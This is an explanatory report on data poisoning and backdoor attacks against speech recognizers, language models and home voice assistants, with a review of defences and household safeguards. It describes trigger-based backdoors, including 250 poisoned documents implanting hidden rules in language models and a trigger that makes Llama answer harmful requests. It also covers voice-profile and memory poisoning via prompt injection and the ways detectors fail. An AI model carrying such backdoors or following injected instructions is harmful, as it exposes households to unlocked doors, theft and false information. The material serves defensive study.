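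The altered recordings came from 250 people, which would be easy for a supplier to arrange but hard for a lone volunteer. The researchers added the clicks digitally in both training and testing, rather than playing them in a room.

A household member's voice is not normally in the training data, so an attacker who wants to impersonate that person has to choose someone in the data who sounds similar and hope the model confuses the two. This worked up to 90% of the time when the voices were very similar, but the researchers had picked the most similar pairs from thousands of speakers.

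A supplier caught selling poisoned data would lose its customers. That risk may not deter a dishonest employee acting alone, in which case the buyer's own checks matter more than the contract.

### Text and audio from the web

An attacker can also publish or edit a web page and wait for a company to collect it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public collection of training text. The estimate does not describe an actual attack.

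If a company trains on audio from the web and uses the captions as transcripts, an attacker could also upload a video whose captions don't match the speech. The attack would fail if the company had software transcribe the sound instead.

An assistant can also repeat a falsehood from the web without any poisoning. An edit to a Wikipedia article, like those that followed Burger King's advertisement, can change what a smart speaker reads out without changing its speech model, so correcting the page corrects the answer. However, a model that learned from the page before it was corrected would still need to be repaired.

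### Why 250 documents can be enough

Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training text. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens. To control 0.1% of that, an attacker would need 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach a language model a hidden rule, which was to write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish.

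With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked on models of every size, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest:

| Model | Poisoned documents | Share of training tokens | Did the backdoor work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 250 | 0.0035% | Yes |
| 13 billion parameters | 250 | 0.00016% | Yes |

The number of poisoned documents can matter more than their percentage of the training data because ordinary documents don't contain the trigger. Adding a million ordinary documents lowers that percentage, but none of them teaches the model to follow the trigger with anything other than gibberish. The researchers suspect that a model mainly needs a certain number of training steps that include poisoned documents to learn the behavior. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset some of the dilution.

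The same pattern appeared in two other tests. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer harmful requests when they contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

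A rule that makes a model write gibberish is simple, though, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. In the German test, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. A rule that produces a useful action may also need more poisoned data. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 poisoned tokens, but in Hu and colleagues' experiments on agents that type commands, about 500,000 worked only occasionally.

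### Why the number may not carry over to speech

A written trigger can be identical every time, but a sound changes with the room, the microphone and the distance. A speech model may therefore need training on many versions of the trigger before it learns to react to it.

Clean recordings can also contradict the hidden rule. If the trigger is a car horn, some clean recordings from homes near a road will contain horns along with correct transcripts. Each one trains the model to ignore the horn, so adding clean data would weaken the attack. The argument for a fixed count is stronger for a sound that almost never occurs in ordinary recordings, such as a particular sequence of tones.

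There is little evidence that the number of poisoned recordings needed stays fixed as a speech data set grows, because the two data sets that Koffas and colleagues compared were both small. The 250-document finding is therefore about text and isn't an estimate of how many recordings would compromise Alexa.

The experiment is relevant to the language model inside a home assistant, which learns from text. Amazon removes duplicates from some of its training data, which might discard the copies if an attacker posted the same page 250 times. It would be less likely to catch 250 different pages, and the poisoned documents in the experiment were all different.

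### Downloaded models and insiders

Anyone can publish a poisoned speech model under an appealing name, but the attacker needs a developer to download it and use it with little further training. A small company that builds a voice assistant around a free speech recognizer is a more likely victim than Amazon, which has its own models and gets others from known companies. The experiments with backdoors that react to one person's voice show what such a model could do, but not how often developers download one.

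Insiders, including some who never write software, have the most direct access to training data. Google says it trains most of its speech models on recordings that people have agreed to share. Human reviewers transcribe some of these recordings, and the models learn to imitate the transcripts. A dishonest reviewer could carry out the standard backdoor attack by writing "unlock" for every clip that contains a whistle. Google's reviewers for Gemini for Home include staff of outside service providers. Apple allows only its own employees to review Siri audio, according to its *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* (October 2026).

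Confidentiality requirements for reviewers protect customers' privacy but do not make the transcripts accurate. Giving the same clip to two reviewers would help more, unless they are working together. An engineer who controls the last stage of training is harder to stop, because they could plant the rule after all the reviews.

The researchers trained or fine-tuned the models used in these experiments, and Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, so the results can't show whether anyone has poisoned a commercial voice assistant. A strange transcript would not prove poisoning, because noise and ordinary errors can also cause one. Investigators would have to show that the same trigger repeatedly produces the same wrong result, then trace that behavior to altered data or a deliberate change in training. Usually only the assistant's maker has the model and data needed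 to do this.

### Which household recordings do the makers use?

The makers also learn from their customers, but on different terms:

| Assistant | Does the maker train on sound recordings? | Does it train on the text of requests? |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Yes, but owners can restrict this | Yes |
| Gemini for Home | Only with separate consent | Yes, while the Home History setting is on |
| Siri | Only if the owner opts in | Yes, if the owner opts in |

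Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* says that people review "an extremely small sample" of customers' interactions to help train the company's models. Customers can delete their recordings, but Amazon may keep using the systems it has already trained on them, so deleting a bad recording does not undo whatever a model learned from it.

Google saves requests to Gemini for Home for 18 months by default, according to *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*. But it does not train its models on the audio or text of requests from unidentified guests. This also makes poisoning harder, because a stranger's voice or a television clip should stay out of the training data unless the system mistakes it for a household member's voice.

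Without the opt-in, Apple still stores transcripts of Siri requests and may review some of them, according to its *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*. A HomePod speaker copies its setting from the iPhone or iPad that set it up, according to *Turn Improve Siri & Dictation on or off*. One person's choice can therefore apply to everyone who talks to the speaker.

In March 2025 Amazon withdrew an option that let some Echo owners keep their recordings out of its cloud. *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) reported that these devices had processed commands themselves until then. Only three models offered the option, according to The Washington Times (2025). Amazon moved the affected owners to a setting called "Don't save recordings", which deletes each recording after Amazon processes the request. They also lost voice ID, Alexa's voice profile, according to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From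 Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*.

The change sent more speech through Amazon's computers, but it is not evidence that Amazon began to train on all of it. Under this setting, Amazon receives the recording but does not keep it. It keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last request in a conversation, partly to improve its services.

### One home among millions

Suppose an attacker puts a trigger in every request from one home. At 50 requests a day, the home produces about 18,000 in a year. Among 100 million homes with the same usage, that is one request in 100 million. The attacker would have no chance if success depended only on that share, but 18,000 clips might be more than enough if it depended on the number of clips.

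But a maker does not have to train on every request. If it used one in 1,000, this home would supply about 18 clips a year, and an attacker who wanted 1,000 clips in a year would need about 55 homes. These figures are only illustrative, because makers do not publish how many requests they use from each home.

The household does not choose the labels either. Residents provide the sound, and a reviewer or a program writes the transcript, so the attacker usually has to work with correct labels. Adversarial audio might let the attacker introduce false ones. If a song caused the transcription program to write "open the front door", the maker could store the song with that false transcript and train another model on the pair. The attacker would then have poisoned the training data through a loudspeaker in the home. This follows from how the two attacks work, but the experiments on adversarial audio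 did not test it.

A broadcast could reach far more homes than an attacker could visit. A popular video that said the wake word and played the trigger might leave similar recordings in thousands of accounts, but many people might notice their speakers lighting up.

### Training on the household's own devices

Federated learning trains a model on many people's devices without collecting their recordings. Each device adjusts its own copy of the model and sends only a summary of the changes to the maker, which combines them. In the simplest version, with n devices,

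new model = old model + (change 1 + change 2 + ... + change n) / n

If 10,000 devices take part, each contributes one ten-thousandth of the update, so an attacker who can only play sounds near one device has very little influence. An attacker who takes over the device's software could do much more by sending a change 10,000 times its normal size, which would offset the division by 10,000. The maker can prevent this by limiting the size of each change, though many compromised devices could still shift the update by sending similar changes.

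Google's *Your data stays private while Assistant's activation technologies improve* describes how the older Google Assistant uses federated learning to detect "Hey Google". The setting is off by default. A device can save up to 20 recordings a day of sounds that nearly activated the assistant and keep them for up to 63 days. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, has federated learning on by default, according to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*.

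Google also uses ephemeral learning, in which a model on its servers learns from speech while the sound is in short-term memory. Google deletes the sound within minutes, and nobody can listen to it. This is good for privacy, but it also means no reviewer can spot a suspicious clip, and an investigator who later found a backdoor would have no recordings to search. Federated learning causes a similar problem because the recordings never leave people's devices.

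### Somebody else's voice in the profile

An attacker who cares about only one home does not need to change the maker's models. Poisoning the household's voice profile may be enough.

In *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication*, Li, Baird and Lin (2022) looked at how people registered their voices with Alexa and Siri. Alexa asked for four phrases and Siri for three. Registration did not retrain the neural network.

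In the researchers' attack, somebody intercepted the registration and replaced half of the owner's recordings with their own. The system then averaged the two voices. Suppose that two numbers could describe a voice, with the owner at (1, 0) and the attacker at (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0, so the system would normally tell them apart. The poisoned profile is the average, (0.5, 0.5), and each person's similarity to it is

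0.5 / (1 × 0.707) = 0.71

The owner and the attacker now match the profile equally well. If the threshold is 0.6, the assistant accepts both, and the owner may never notice a problem.

The researchers tested two speaker recognition networks, each on two collections of speech. Even when they did not poison the networks, the attack succeeded between 88.0% and 99.7% of the time. Also poisoning the networks raised the success rate in some tests and lowered it in others, so most of the danger came from the false samples in the profile.

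An attacker working over the internet would have to get between the device and the server during registration, which properly working encryption should prevent. A housemate might instead speak two of the four phrases. The researchers did not try this on Alexa or Siri, and either system might reject a mixture of voices.

A voice profile can also change after registration. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* explains that Alexa updates its model of a person's voice over time and can learn a voice during conversation. If Alexa mistook a similar voice for the registered one often enough, these updates might move the profile towards that voice. This would depend on which recordings Amazon uses in the updates.

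Li and colleagues also built a detector called Guardian to find profiles that contain two people's voices. It takes the lists of numbers from two recordings in a profile, arranges them in alternating rows of a grid, and looks for patterns that differ between normal and mixed profiles. It repeats this for ten pairs of recordings before deciding whether the profile is mixed.

| What the attacker put in the profile | Mixed profiles caught | Normal profiles wrongly flagged |
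|---|---|---|
| Their own voice, in clear recordings | 95.2% | 5.7% |
| Their own voice, in noisier recordings | 83.1% | 13.5% |
| A clone of the owner's voice | 13.6% | 0.5% |

Guardian also caught only 27% of attackers whose voices were close enough to the owner's to pass a simple similarity check. A separate clone detector caught 93.9% of the profiles with cloned speech but only 5% of those with another person's real voice, so a maker would need both Guardian and the clone detector.

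Attacks would be much rarer in practice than in these tests. If one in 1,000 new profiles were mixed, Guardian would flag about 57 normal profiles for every mixed one, even with clear recordings. These false alarms are more tolerable at registration than during daily requests, because people register a voice only occasionally and can record the phrases again. The tests are from 2022 and used research networks, so they are weak evidence of how well the attack or the detector would work on a current assistant.

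### False facts in the assistant's memory

The Remember This feature in Alexa+ saves notes on request. It can also remember preferences from conversation, such as a liking for Thai food. Amazon warns that anyone using the household's devices may be able to access the notes. So a guest might be able to ask Alexa to remember a false phone number for the family's bank, and Alexa could give that number to the owner weeks later.

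The assistant's memory stores notes as text that the language model can look up when it answers. These notes are not training data, and they leave the model's internal numbers unchanged. A note affects one account, takes effect immediately and stops working once the owner deletes it. A backdoor from poisoned training data can affect everyone who uses the model, and no household can remove it. SafeBreach's attack therefore used prompt injection, not data poisoning, to save the false name in Gemini's memory.

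However, Amazon may use notes to improve its services, so a false note could later also become training data.

When somebody shares an email or file with Alexa+, the assistant extracts information from it, and Amazon may keep that information even after the owner deletes the original. An owner who finds a false date in a forwarded email would also have to check any calendar entries and reminders that Alexa created from it.

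## Can a poisoned speech model be detected or cleaned?

Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal a well-made backdoor, so a defender has to look for the hidden rule itself by screening the training data, examining or repairing the finished model, or checking each request. Researchers have tested most of these methods on small models that recognize single words or a fixed set of speakers, and almost always against attackers who did not adapt to the defence.

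### Screening the training data

A maker can record who supplied each training clip, who transcribed it and when, and store a digital fingerprint of the file. If someone alters the file later, the fingerprint no longer matches. Fingerprints can't reveal poison that was already in a clip when it arrived, but the records let the maker find and discard everything supplied or transcribed by someone who turns out to be dishonest.

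A second speech recognizer can check the labels. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 clips contain some other word but carry the label "unlock". If the second recognizer mistranscribes 5% of clean clips, its output will differ from the label on about 495 of the 9,900 clean clips and on nearly all the altered ones, so a person has to listen to about 600 clips instead of 10,000. The check works only if the second recognizer was not trained on the same poisoned data.

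Other methods look for clips that a model represents in an unusual way. Tran, Li and Madry proposed one of these, spectral signatures, in 2018. It works on one label at a time:

1. Train a trial model on all the data, including any poison.
2. Run every clip labelled "unlock" through it and save Φ, the list of numbers that the model computes just before its final decision.
3. Subtract the average list from each one.
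4. Find the direction, v, in which the remaining lists vary most.
5. Score each clip by how far it lies from the average in that direction:

score = (v · (Φ(clip) − average))²

6. Discard the clips with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

Suppose two numbers represent each clip. The 1,000 genuine "unlock" clips lie at (1, 0), and the 100 altered ones lie at (1, 2) because the trial model has learned to react to the whistle. The average is (1, 0.18), and the lists vary only in the second number. A genuine clip scores 0.18², or 0.03, and an altered clip scores 1.82², or 3.3, about 100 times as much.

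Activation clustering, a related method, sorts the lists for each label into two groups and checks whether one group is suspiciously small and separate.

Poisoned clips with correct labels are harder to find. The second recognizer transcribes such a clip as "unlock", which matches its label, so the clip isn't flagged. The altered clips also contain the genuine word, so the model may represent them much like unaltered ones. If they lay at (1, 0.5) in the example, they would score 0.2, the same as a genuine clip placed there by the speaker's accent. Discarding the highest-scoring clips might then remove people with unusual voices from the training data and leave many of the poisoned clips.

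An attacker can also reduce the separation on purpose. Qi and colleagues did this with image models in 2023 by adding some pictures that contained the trigger but kept their correct labels.

The 2025 survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* describes a method that screens audio data before training. But the speech experiments covered here do not show how well such methods work on the huge datasets used to train commercial assistants.

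### Searching the finished model for a trigger

A developer who downloads a model may never see its training data. One option is to search for a sound that makes the model misbehave. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image models, does this by calculating the smallest addition that pushes most inputs towards a chosen answer. For sound, the quantity to minimize would be

average loss(x + δ, t) + λ·(size of δ)

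Here x is an ordinary clip, δ is the added sound, t is the answer under test, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes large additions. The defender repeats the search for every possible answer. If nine words need a loud addition and "unlock" needs only a faint one, the model probably contains a shortcut to "unlock".

A defender can look for a trigger with ten searches if a model recognizes only ten words, but a speech recognizer can write any sentence, and the defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose. Some backdoors have no target sentence. The siren backdoor that Yun and colleagues planted in a speech encoder only makes the transcript wrong. They also made a version that reacts to a beep followed by a bark. That sequence raised the word error rate from 11.4% to 81.9%, but the rate stayed below 15% with either sound alone or with the two in reverse order. A search that tried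 one short sound at a time would miss this trigger. An added sound also can't reproduce a trigger such as slow speech or a particular person's voice.

### Pruning and retraining

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. Fine-pruning is based on the idea that a backdoor may use neurons, the small computing units of a network, that do little when the model processes normal input. The defender runs clean clips through the model, removes the neurons that respond least, and trains the remaining network on clean data to repair the damage.

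Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested this on models that recognize single words. The attackers had poisoned 10% of the training clips, and the defender had clean clips amounting to 5% of the training data. On one network, fine-pruning cut the average attack success rate from 92% to 25%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary clips from 95% to 32%.

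Training on clean clips without pruning kept the accuracy above 90% on the same network but left most of the backdoor in place. Three attacks tested afterwards still succeeded 72%, 99% and 100% of the time. Clean clips do not contain the trigger, so if a model already recognizes them well, training on them does little to change its response to the trigger.

Zhou and colleagues noticed that the neurons involved in the backdoor usually had steeper gradients on clean clips, meaning that small changes to them would alter the loss more. Their own method therefore retrains the model to minimize

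loss + λ·|gradient of the loss|

The second part pushes the model towards settings where small changes matter less, which weakens those neurons more than others. The table gives averages over the attacks that the researchers tried on each network, with ten words to recognize:

| Network | Attack success: before, after pruning, after the new method | Ordinary accuracy: before, after pruning, after the new method |
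|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 92%, 25%, 10% | 95%, 32%, 90% |
| LSTM | 95%, 80%, 11% | 95%, 71%, 87% |
| Small CNN | 100%, 65%, 32% | 91%, 63%, 81% |
| KWT | 96%, 20%, 17% | 91%, 72%, 84% |
| EAT | 100%, 0%, 3% | 95%, 10%, 95% |

Pruning appears to beat the new method on EAT, but an accuracy of 10% on ten words is no better than guessing.

FlowMur, an attack that keeps the labels correct, was among the hardest to remove. On the ResNet with 30 words, it succeeded 41% of the time before the new method and 42% afterwards. On the LSTM with 30 words, the rate fell from 47% to 3%, so the result depends heavily on the network. The researchers varied the amount of clean data for three other attacks, and more data generally helped. They did not test an attacker who planned for the defence.

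Clean retraining has worked better on some larger models. It removed the voice-triggered backdoor from Whisper-medium, though not reliably from Qwen2.5-Omni. Removing the siren backdoor took so much retraining that Yun and colleagues consider the defence burdensome, and a developer would have to repeat it for every task. A maker therefore can't assume that its usual fine-tuning has cleaned a downloaded model.

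### Everyday sounds as triggers in Whisper

If the trigger is a sound such as a car horn, an assistant could remove it from the recording before the speech model receives it. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta, 2024) tests both an attack and this defence on Whisper Tiny, which transcribes whole sentences and is the smallest version of OpenAI's recognizer, with 39 million parameters.

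The researchers imagined a laboratory that downloads a set of recordings to teach Whisper the vocabulary for a robotic vehicle. Seven people each read 100 phrases aloud. They set some recordings aside for testing and added noisy copies to the rest, which produced 1,700 training clips. The researchers added a trigger sound to the beginning or end of some clips and an extra command to their transcripts. The triggers were a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift, and a forklift's reversing alarm with two or three beeps. The commands ranged from "reboot" to "move forward and stop".

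They fine-tuned Whisper 500 times with different triggers, commands and poisoning rates. When 5% of the clips (about 85) were poisoned, every trigger succeeded about 90% of the time on average when it came before or after speech. The sound of the hydraulic lift succeeded only about 60% of the time when it played alone, perhaps because it resembled the industrial noise in the other training clips. Longer commands were not clearly harder to plant. The word error rate on ordinary speech changed by less than half a percentage point.

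This is stronger evidence about voice assistants than an attack on a ten-word model, because the backdoor added a complete command to the transcript. But the attacker poisoned a small fine-tuning set, not Whisper's much larger original training set. The researchers also supplied all the test sounds as files, so the experiment does not show how well the triggers would work across a living room.

### Removing everything except speech

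The defence in *Hidden in Plain Sound* uses voice activity detection, which scores how likely a short stretch of sound is to contain speech. It first lowers the recording's volume, because this reduced the scores of other sounds but hardly affected those of real speech. It then divides the recording into pieces of 32 or 64 milliseconds, scores each one and discards those below a threshold. Finally, it joins the remaining pieces, restores the volume and passes the result to Whisper.

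The researchers tested the filter on five kinds of backdoor, each with a 2% poisoning rate. It nearly eliminated the finger snap and the hydraulic lift. When the car horn followed speech, however, its success rate fell only from about 90% to 60%. The detector takes earlier audio into account when it scores each new piece, so a long sentence may make the horn that follows it look like speech. Triggers were also harder to filter out when people were talking in the background.

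Stricter filtering also removes parts of real words. Without the filter, Whisper got 1% of words wrong on the test phrases. The researchers' recommended compromise settings raised this to 4%, and the harshest settings raised it to 9.5%. An assistant could still process speech faster than a person speaks it, so the main drawback is lower accuracy rather than delay. The researchers did not test an attacker who adapted the trigger to the filter.

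The filter can't remove a trigger that is part of the voice. If the model reacts to slow speech, the slowness is in the same pieces of sound as the words, so the filter either keeps both or deletes the command. The same applies to emotion, pitch and the speaker's identity. This is why a similar filter worked against the noise trigger but not the speed trigger in the tests by Lin and colleagues.

*Speed Master* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found speed difficult to filter out. The attack made speaker recognition models identify outsiders as a registered user when the recording played at 80% of normal speed. It succeeded at least 98.7% of the time with 0.6% to 2% of the training data poisoned. In the paper's tests, noise reduction and three other filters left the success rate above 99%, and one of the filters cut accuracy on ordinary speech from about 91% to 67%.

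Disguising the voice can remove the speaker's identity, but Krčo and colleagues largely defeated this by training the backdoor on disguised recordings as well.

### How SpeechGuard screens a request

Another approach is to alter the recording and check whether the model's output changes as much as it should. If a second voice saying "yes" is mixed into a recording of "stop", an ordinary model's confidence drops. A backdoored model may still output "unlock" with high confidence if the recording contains its trigger, whatever else is mixed in.

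STRIP, a 2019 method, uses this difference to detect triggers. In *SpeechGuard*, Xin and Lv (2026) adapted STRIP to sound and added a second stage that tries to remove the trigger. They posted the manuscript in July 2026, but it is a 2024 conference paper, so its tests predate the current assistants.

SpeechGuard makes several copies of the request and mixes each with a different recording. It adjusts the volume of each recording so that the request always has ten times the recording's power. STRIP did not adjust for volume, so the same recording could drown out a quiet request but barely disturb a loud one.

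The model then gives a probability for every word it knows, and SpeechGuard calculates the entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

entropy = −(p1·log2 p1 + p2·log2 p2 + ...)

The entropy is 1 if the model gives two words equal probability, and 0.08 if it gives one of them 99%. SpeechGuard averages the entropy over all the copies and flags the request if the average is too low. To set the threshold, the defender measures this average for 1,000 clean recordings and chooses what share of them to flag by mistake.

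Xin and Lv tested two small networks, one convolutional and one recurrent, on ten command words and on spoken digits. They used three triggers: random noise, an environmental sound such as a whistle, and a 6 kHz tone. The paper calls the tone ultrasonic, but people can easily hear 6 kHz. With 1% of the training clips poisoned, every attack succeeded more than 99% of the time. These are the shares of triggered commands that the detector missed:

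| Trigger | Convolutional, 1% false alarms | Convolutional, 5% false alarms | Recurrent, 1% false alarms | Recurrent, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Environmental sound | 1.5% | 0.8% | 16.1% | 6.5% |
| 6 kHz tone | 0.7% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 5.2% |

The results on digits were similar. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector missed at most 1.5% of the triggers on the convolutional network and between 6% and 11% on the recurrent one.

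### Cleaning a flagged request

SpeechGuard filters a flagged request instead of refusing it. It divides the sound into a grid of short time intervals and narrow frequency bands, and a neural network predicts which cells contain mostly speech. SpeechGuard sets the other cells to zero and passes the remaining sound to the model.

This brought the attack success rate below 10% in every test. The models then correctly recognized 86% to 95% of the cleaned commands when the trigger was the environmental sound or the tone, but only 61% when it was random noise. Noise is spread over many cells, so removing it also removes a lot of speech.

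Cleaning a wrongly flagged request is therefore less disruptive than refusing it. In a household that makes 50 requests a day, a 5% false positive rate would mean 2.5 wrongly flagged requests a day. With the environmental sound, cleaning reduced accuracy on harmless clips by at most 10.6 percentage points, which would cause about one extra mistake every four days among those requests. With random noise, the loss was between 14 and 36 points.

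But the cleaning network has to be trained on examples of the trigger. Xin and Lv used 100 triggered clips that the detector had caught, paired with clean ones. A single home would not have 100 such clips when an attack began, although a manufacturer might collect them from many homes.

Xin and Lv did not test an attacker who adapts to their defense. They assumed that the trigger works with any speech and mostly occupies different frequencies from the speech, but an attacker can choose a trigger that meets neither condition. When Ye and colleagues applied STRIP to their speed triggers, the entropy of poisoned and clean speech overlapped too much for STRIP to separate them. They did not test SpeechGuard, but its detector relies on the same principle.

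### Answers that change too easily

Some triggers are fragile rather than dominant. For example, the echo of a particular room may stop working as a trigger when software adds another echo. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for the abnormal behaviour of both dominant and fragile triggers.

STEP mixes other speech into the recording, as STRIP does, and checks whether the model's answer changes too rarely. It also makes 11 milder changes to the recording, such as adding noise or echo or slightly altering the speed. These should not affect the answer to an ordinary recording, so an answer that changes often suggests a fragile trigger. STEP learns the normal pattern from clean recordings and needs only the model's final answer, not its probabilities.

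The researchers poisoned 20% of the training data for a speaker recognition model and tried seven attacks. These are some of the equal error rates for telling triggered speech from clean speech:

| Trigger | STRIP | STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Steady tone | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Emotional speech | 29.7% | 6.8% |
| Echo of a room | 30.2% | 7.5% |
| Average of all seven | 13.5% | 4.5% |

The milder changes account for most of the improvement. On emotional speech, mixing alone had an equal error rate of 45%, close to guessing. STEP was less accurate on two small command recognizers, with average error rates of 10.6% and 11.7%. The researchers also played speech containing the trigger through a loudspeaker to three phones in a meeting room, and STEP detected every attack that had worked. That test used only ten recordings for each combination of attack, task and phone.

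Wang and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker would face a conflict, because a trigger strong enough to survive the milder changes would probably also dominate a mixture of voices. They did not test this argument, or test STEP on transcription, where it would have to compare whole sentences instead of single answers.

STEP might miss a backdoor triggered by the owner's voice. If the household supplied the clean recordings from which STEP learns, all of the owner's clips would contain the trigger, and STEP might learn to treat the trigger's effects as normal.

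### Access, coverage and cost

In the table, "untested" means that the speech experiments described above did not include an attacker who designed the backdoor around that defence.

| Defence | Access needed | Triggers covered | Cost to normal accuracy | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second recognizer | Training data | Any trigger planted with wrong labels | Little, if people review the flagged clips | Correct labels avoid it |
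| Spectral signatures, activation clustering | Training data and a trial model | Those that the model represents separately | Depends on how many genuine clips are lost | Weakened in image models |
| Trigger search | The model's internals and clean clips | Added sounds with a fixed result | None, since it only inspects | Untested |
| Fine-pruning | The model and clean clips | Varied widely between networks | Severe, for example from 95% to 32% | Untested |
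| Ordinary clean retraining | The model and clean clips | Worked on some larger models, failed on a small one | About 1 to 2 points on the small model | Untested |
| Zhou and colleagues' retraining | The model and clean clips | Most of seven attacks, less reliably with correct labels | From under 1 to about 10 points on average | Untested |
| Voice activity detection | The recording | Sounds outside the speech | Word errors rose from 1% to 4% at the suggested settings | Untested, but a trigger in the voice avoids it |
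| Voice disguise | The recording | A particular person's voice | Not measured | 53% to 99% of attacks succeeded |
| SpeechGuard | The model's probabilities and clean clips | Added sounds that dominate the answer | Up to 36 points on wrongly flagged clips | Untested |
| STEP | The model's answers and clean clips | All seven tested, including emotion and echo | About 4.5% false alarms when misses are equally common | Untested |

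A tester without access to the model could try something like STEP on a smart speaker by playing altered versions of a request and reading the transcripts in the account's log. STEP needs 26 extra runs for each request, which is easy in software but slow through a loudspeaker. The tester would also have to include the trigger by luck, because a detector that examines requests can't find anything unless the trigger is present.

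## What limits the damage when an attack gets through?

Some attacks will pass every detector, and a voice check accepts the owner even when an attacker has tricked them into speaking. Other safeguards restrict what a request can do, so they don't depend on telling false commands from genuine ones.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken confirmation | Misheard requests, stray sentences from the television | A recorded "yes", a misleading question, a recognizer that turns "no" into something else |
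| Spoken PIN with a limit on attempts | Anyone who doesn't know the PIN, whether they use a voice, light or ultrasound | Overhearing the PIN, or tricking the owner into saying it |
| Approval on a phone | Commands that arrive only as sound, even in the owner's voice | Somebody with access to the phone, or an owner who approves without reading |
| Narrow permissions | Any request for a blocked action, however it arrives | Harm done with the actions that remain, or an automation with wider powers |
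| Spending limit | One large loss | Many small payments |
| Activity log | Repeated attacks, if somebody reads it | A single attack that nobody can undo, or an attacker who deletes entries |
| Physical microphone switch | Commands by sound or light while the microphone is off | Attacks by message or phone, or somebody who switches it back on |

### Saying "yes" and saying a PIN

Spoken confirmation is mainly useful against mistakes. Loynds (2026) reports in *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?* that an Echo sent a voice message to one of its owner's contacts in 2018, which Amazon attributed to misheard speech. Asking before sending a message gives people a chance to object, provided someone hears the question and the assistant understands the answer.

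An attacker can answer the assistant's question through a loudspeaker, or trick the owner into giving the answer, as SafeBreach did with Gemini. The answer may not need a wake word, because Gemini for Home has an optional feature that keeps the microphone on for a few seconds after each response. Google (2026) says that once a household turns the feature on, it works for everyone, including guests, and that the company has also improved the assistant's ability to ignore background conversation.

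Google's *Secondary User Verification*, written for developers who connect devices to the older Google Assistant, advises against relying on a plain yes-or-no confirmation for security devices. It requires a PIN for unlocking a lock, disarming an alarm, or opening a garage or window. Yet Gemini opened a window for SafeBreach after a "yes". Perhaps the software listed the device as something else, such as a shutter, in which case the protection depended on how the device was labelled.

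A PIN helps only if the number of guesses is limited. If a lock allows three wrong attempts a day, an attacker can try 1,095 of the 10,000 four-digit PINs in a year, which gives an 11% chance of finding a random one. If voice unlocking stays off after three failures until the owner restores it, the chance remains 0.03%. Google's guidance gives device makers a way to report too many failed attempts but lets them choose the limit.

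An attacker who has overheard the PIN doesn't need to guess it, a risk that Make Tech Easier's *How to Avoid Accidental Voice Purchasing with Amazon Alexa* points out to parents. Loynds also describes research from 2019 in which a malicious Alexa skill tried to trick users into revealing their passwords. An attacker could use the same trick to ask for a PIN.

### Another device, fewer powers

Requiring approval on a phone moves the decision to a device that an attacker can't operate by speaking in the living room. The phone's screen should show the details of the actual action, such as the amount and recipient of a payment. The service that carries out the action should write that text, because a language model that has followed an attacker's instructions might also describe the action misleadingly. Phone approval gives little protection from an abusive partner who controls the account or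 knows the phone's passcode.

Narrow permissions block risky commands outright, so the assistant doesn't have to judge whether they are genuine. SimpliSafe, which sells home alarms and locks, lets Alexa and Google Assistant lock the door but blocks every spoken request to unlock it, according to its page *Can I use Amazon Alexa or Google Assistant to communicate to my Smart Lock*. In January 2026, Google added an option for home automations to arm a security system, but not to disarm it. Under these limits, a false command could still lock the door or arm the system, but that is usually less harmful than unlocking or disarming it.

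Keeping an assistant from controlling locks and doors also limits the damage from instructions hidden in messages. When Google connected its Gemini phone app to home devices in 2024, it excluded locks, gates and garage doors. In *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, Willison (2024) took the exclusions as a sign that Google had considered prompt injection "at least a bit".

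Permissions have to cover combinations of tools as well as single ones. Reading a calendar and sending an email are each harmless, but together they let AudioHijack's hidden sound send the owner's appointments to a stranger. Saved automations can also bypass a restriction. Schlage, a lock maker, says owners can include unlocking in an Alexa routine, a set of actions that runs together. Anyone who sets one up should check whether it still asks for the PIN.

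A spending limit leaves the attack possible but caps the loss:

greatest loss = daily limit × days until somebody notices

With a limit of $100 a day and an owner who looks at the account once a week, that is $700.

### Logs and the microphone switch

How quickly someone notices an attack depends on the log. Google says owners can review past commands to Gemini for Home in its Home History. An entry for a request that nobody made is a useful warning, but it doesn't undo harm such as a stolen parcel or a door left open all afternoon. An immediate notification to every adult in the home would be harder for one of them to hide than a log entry.

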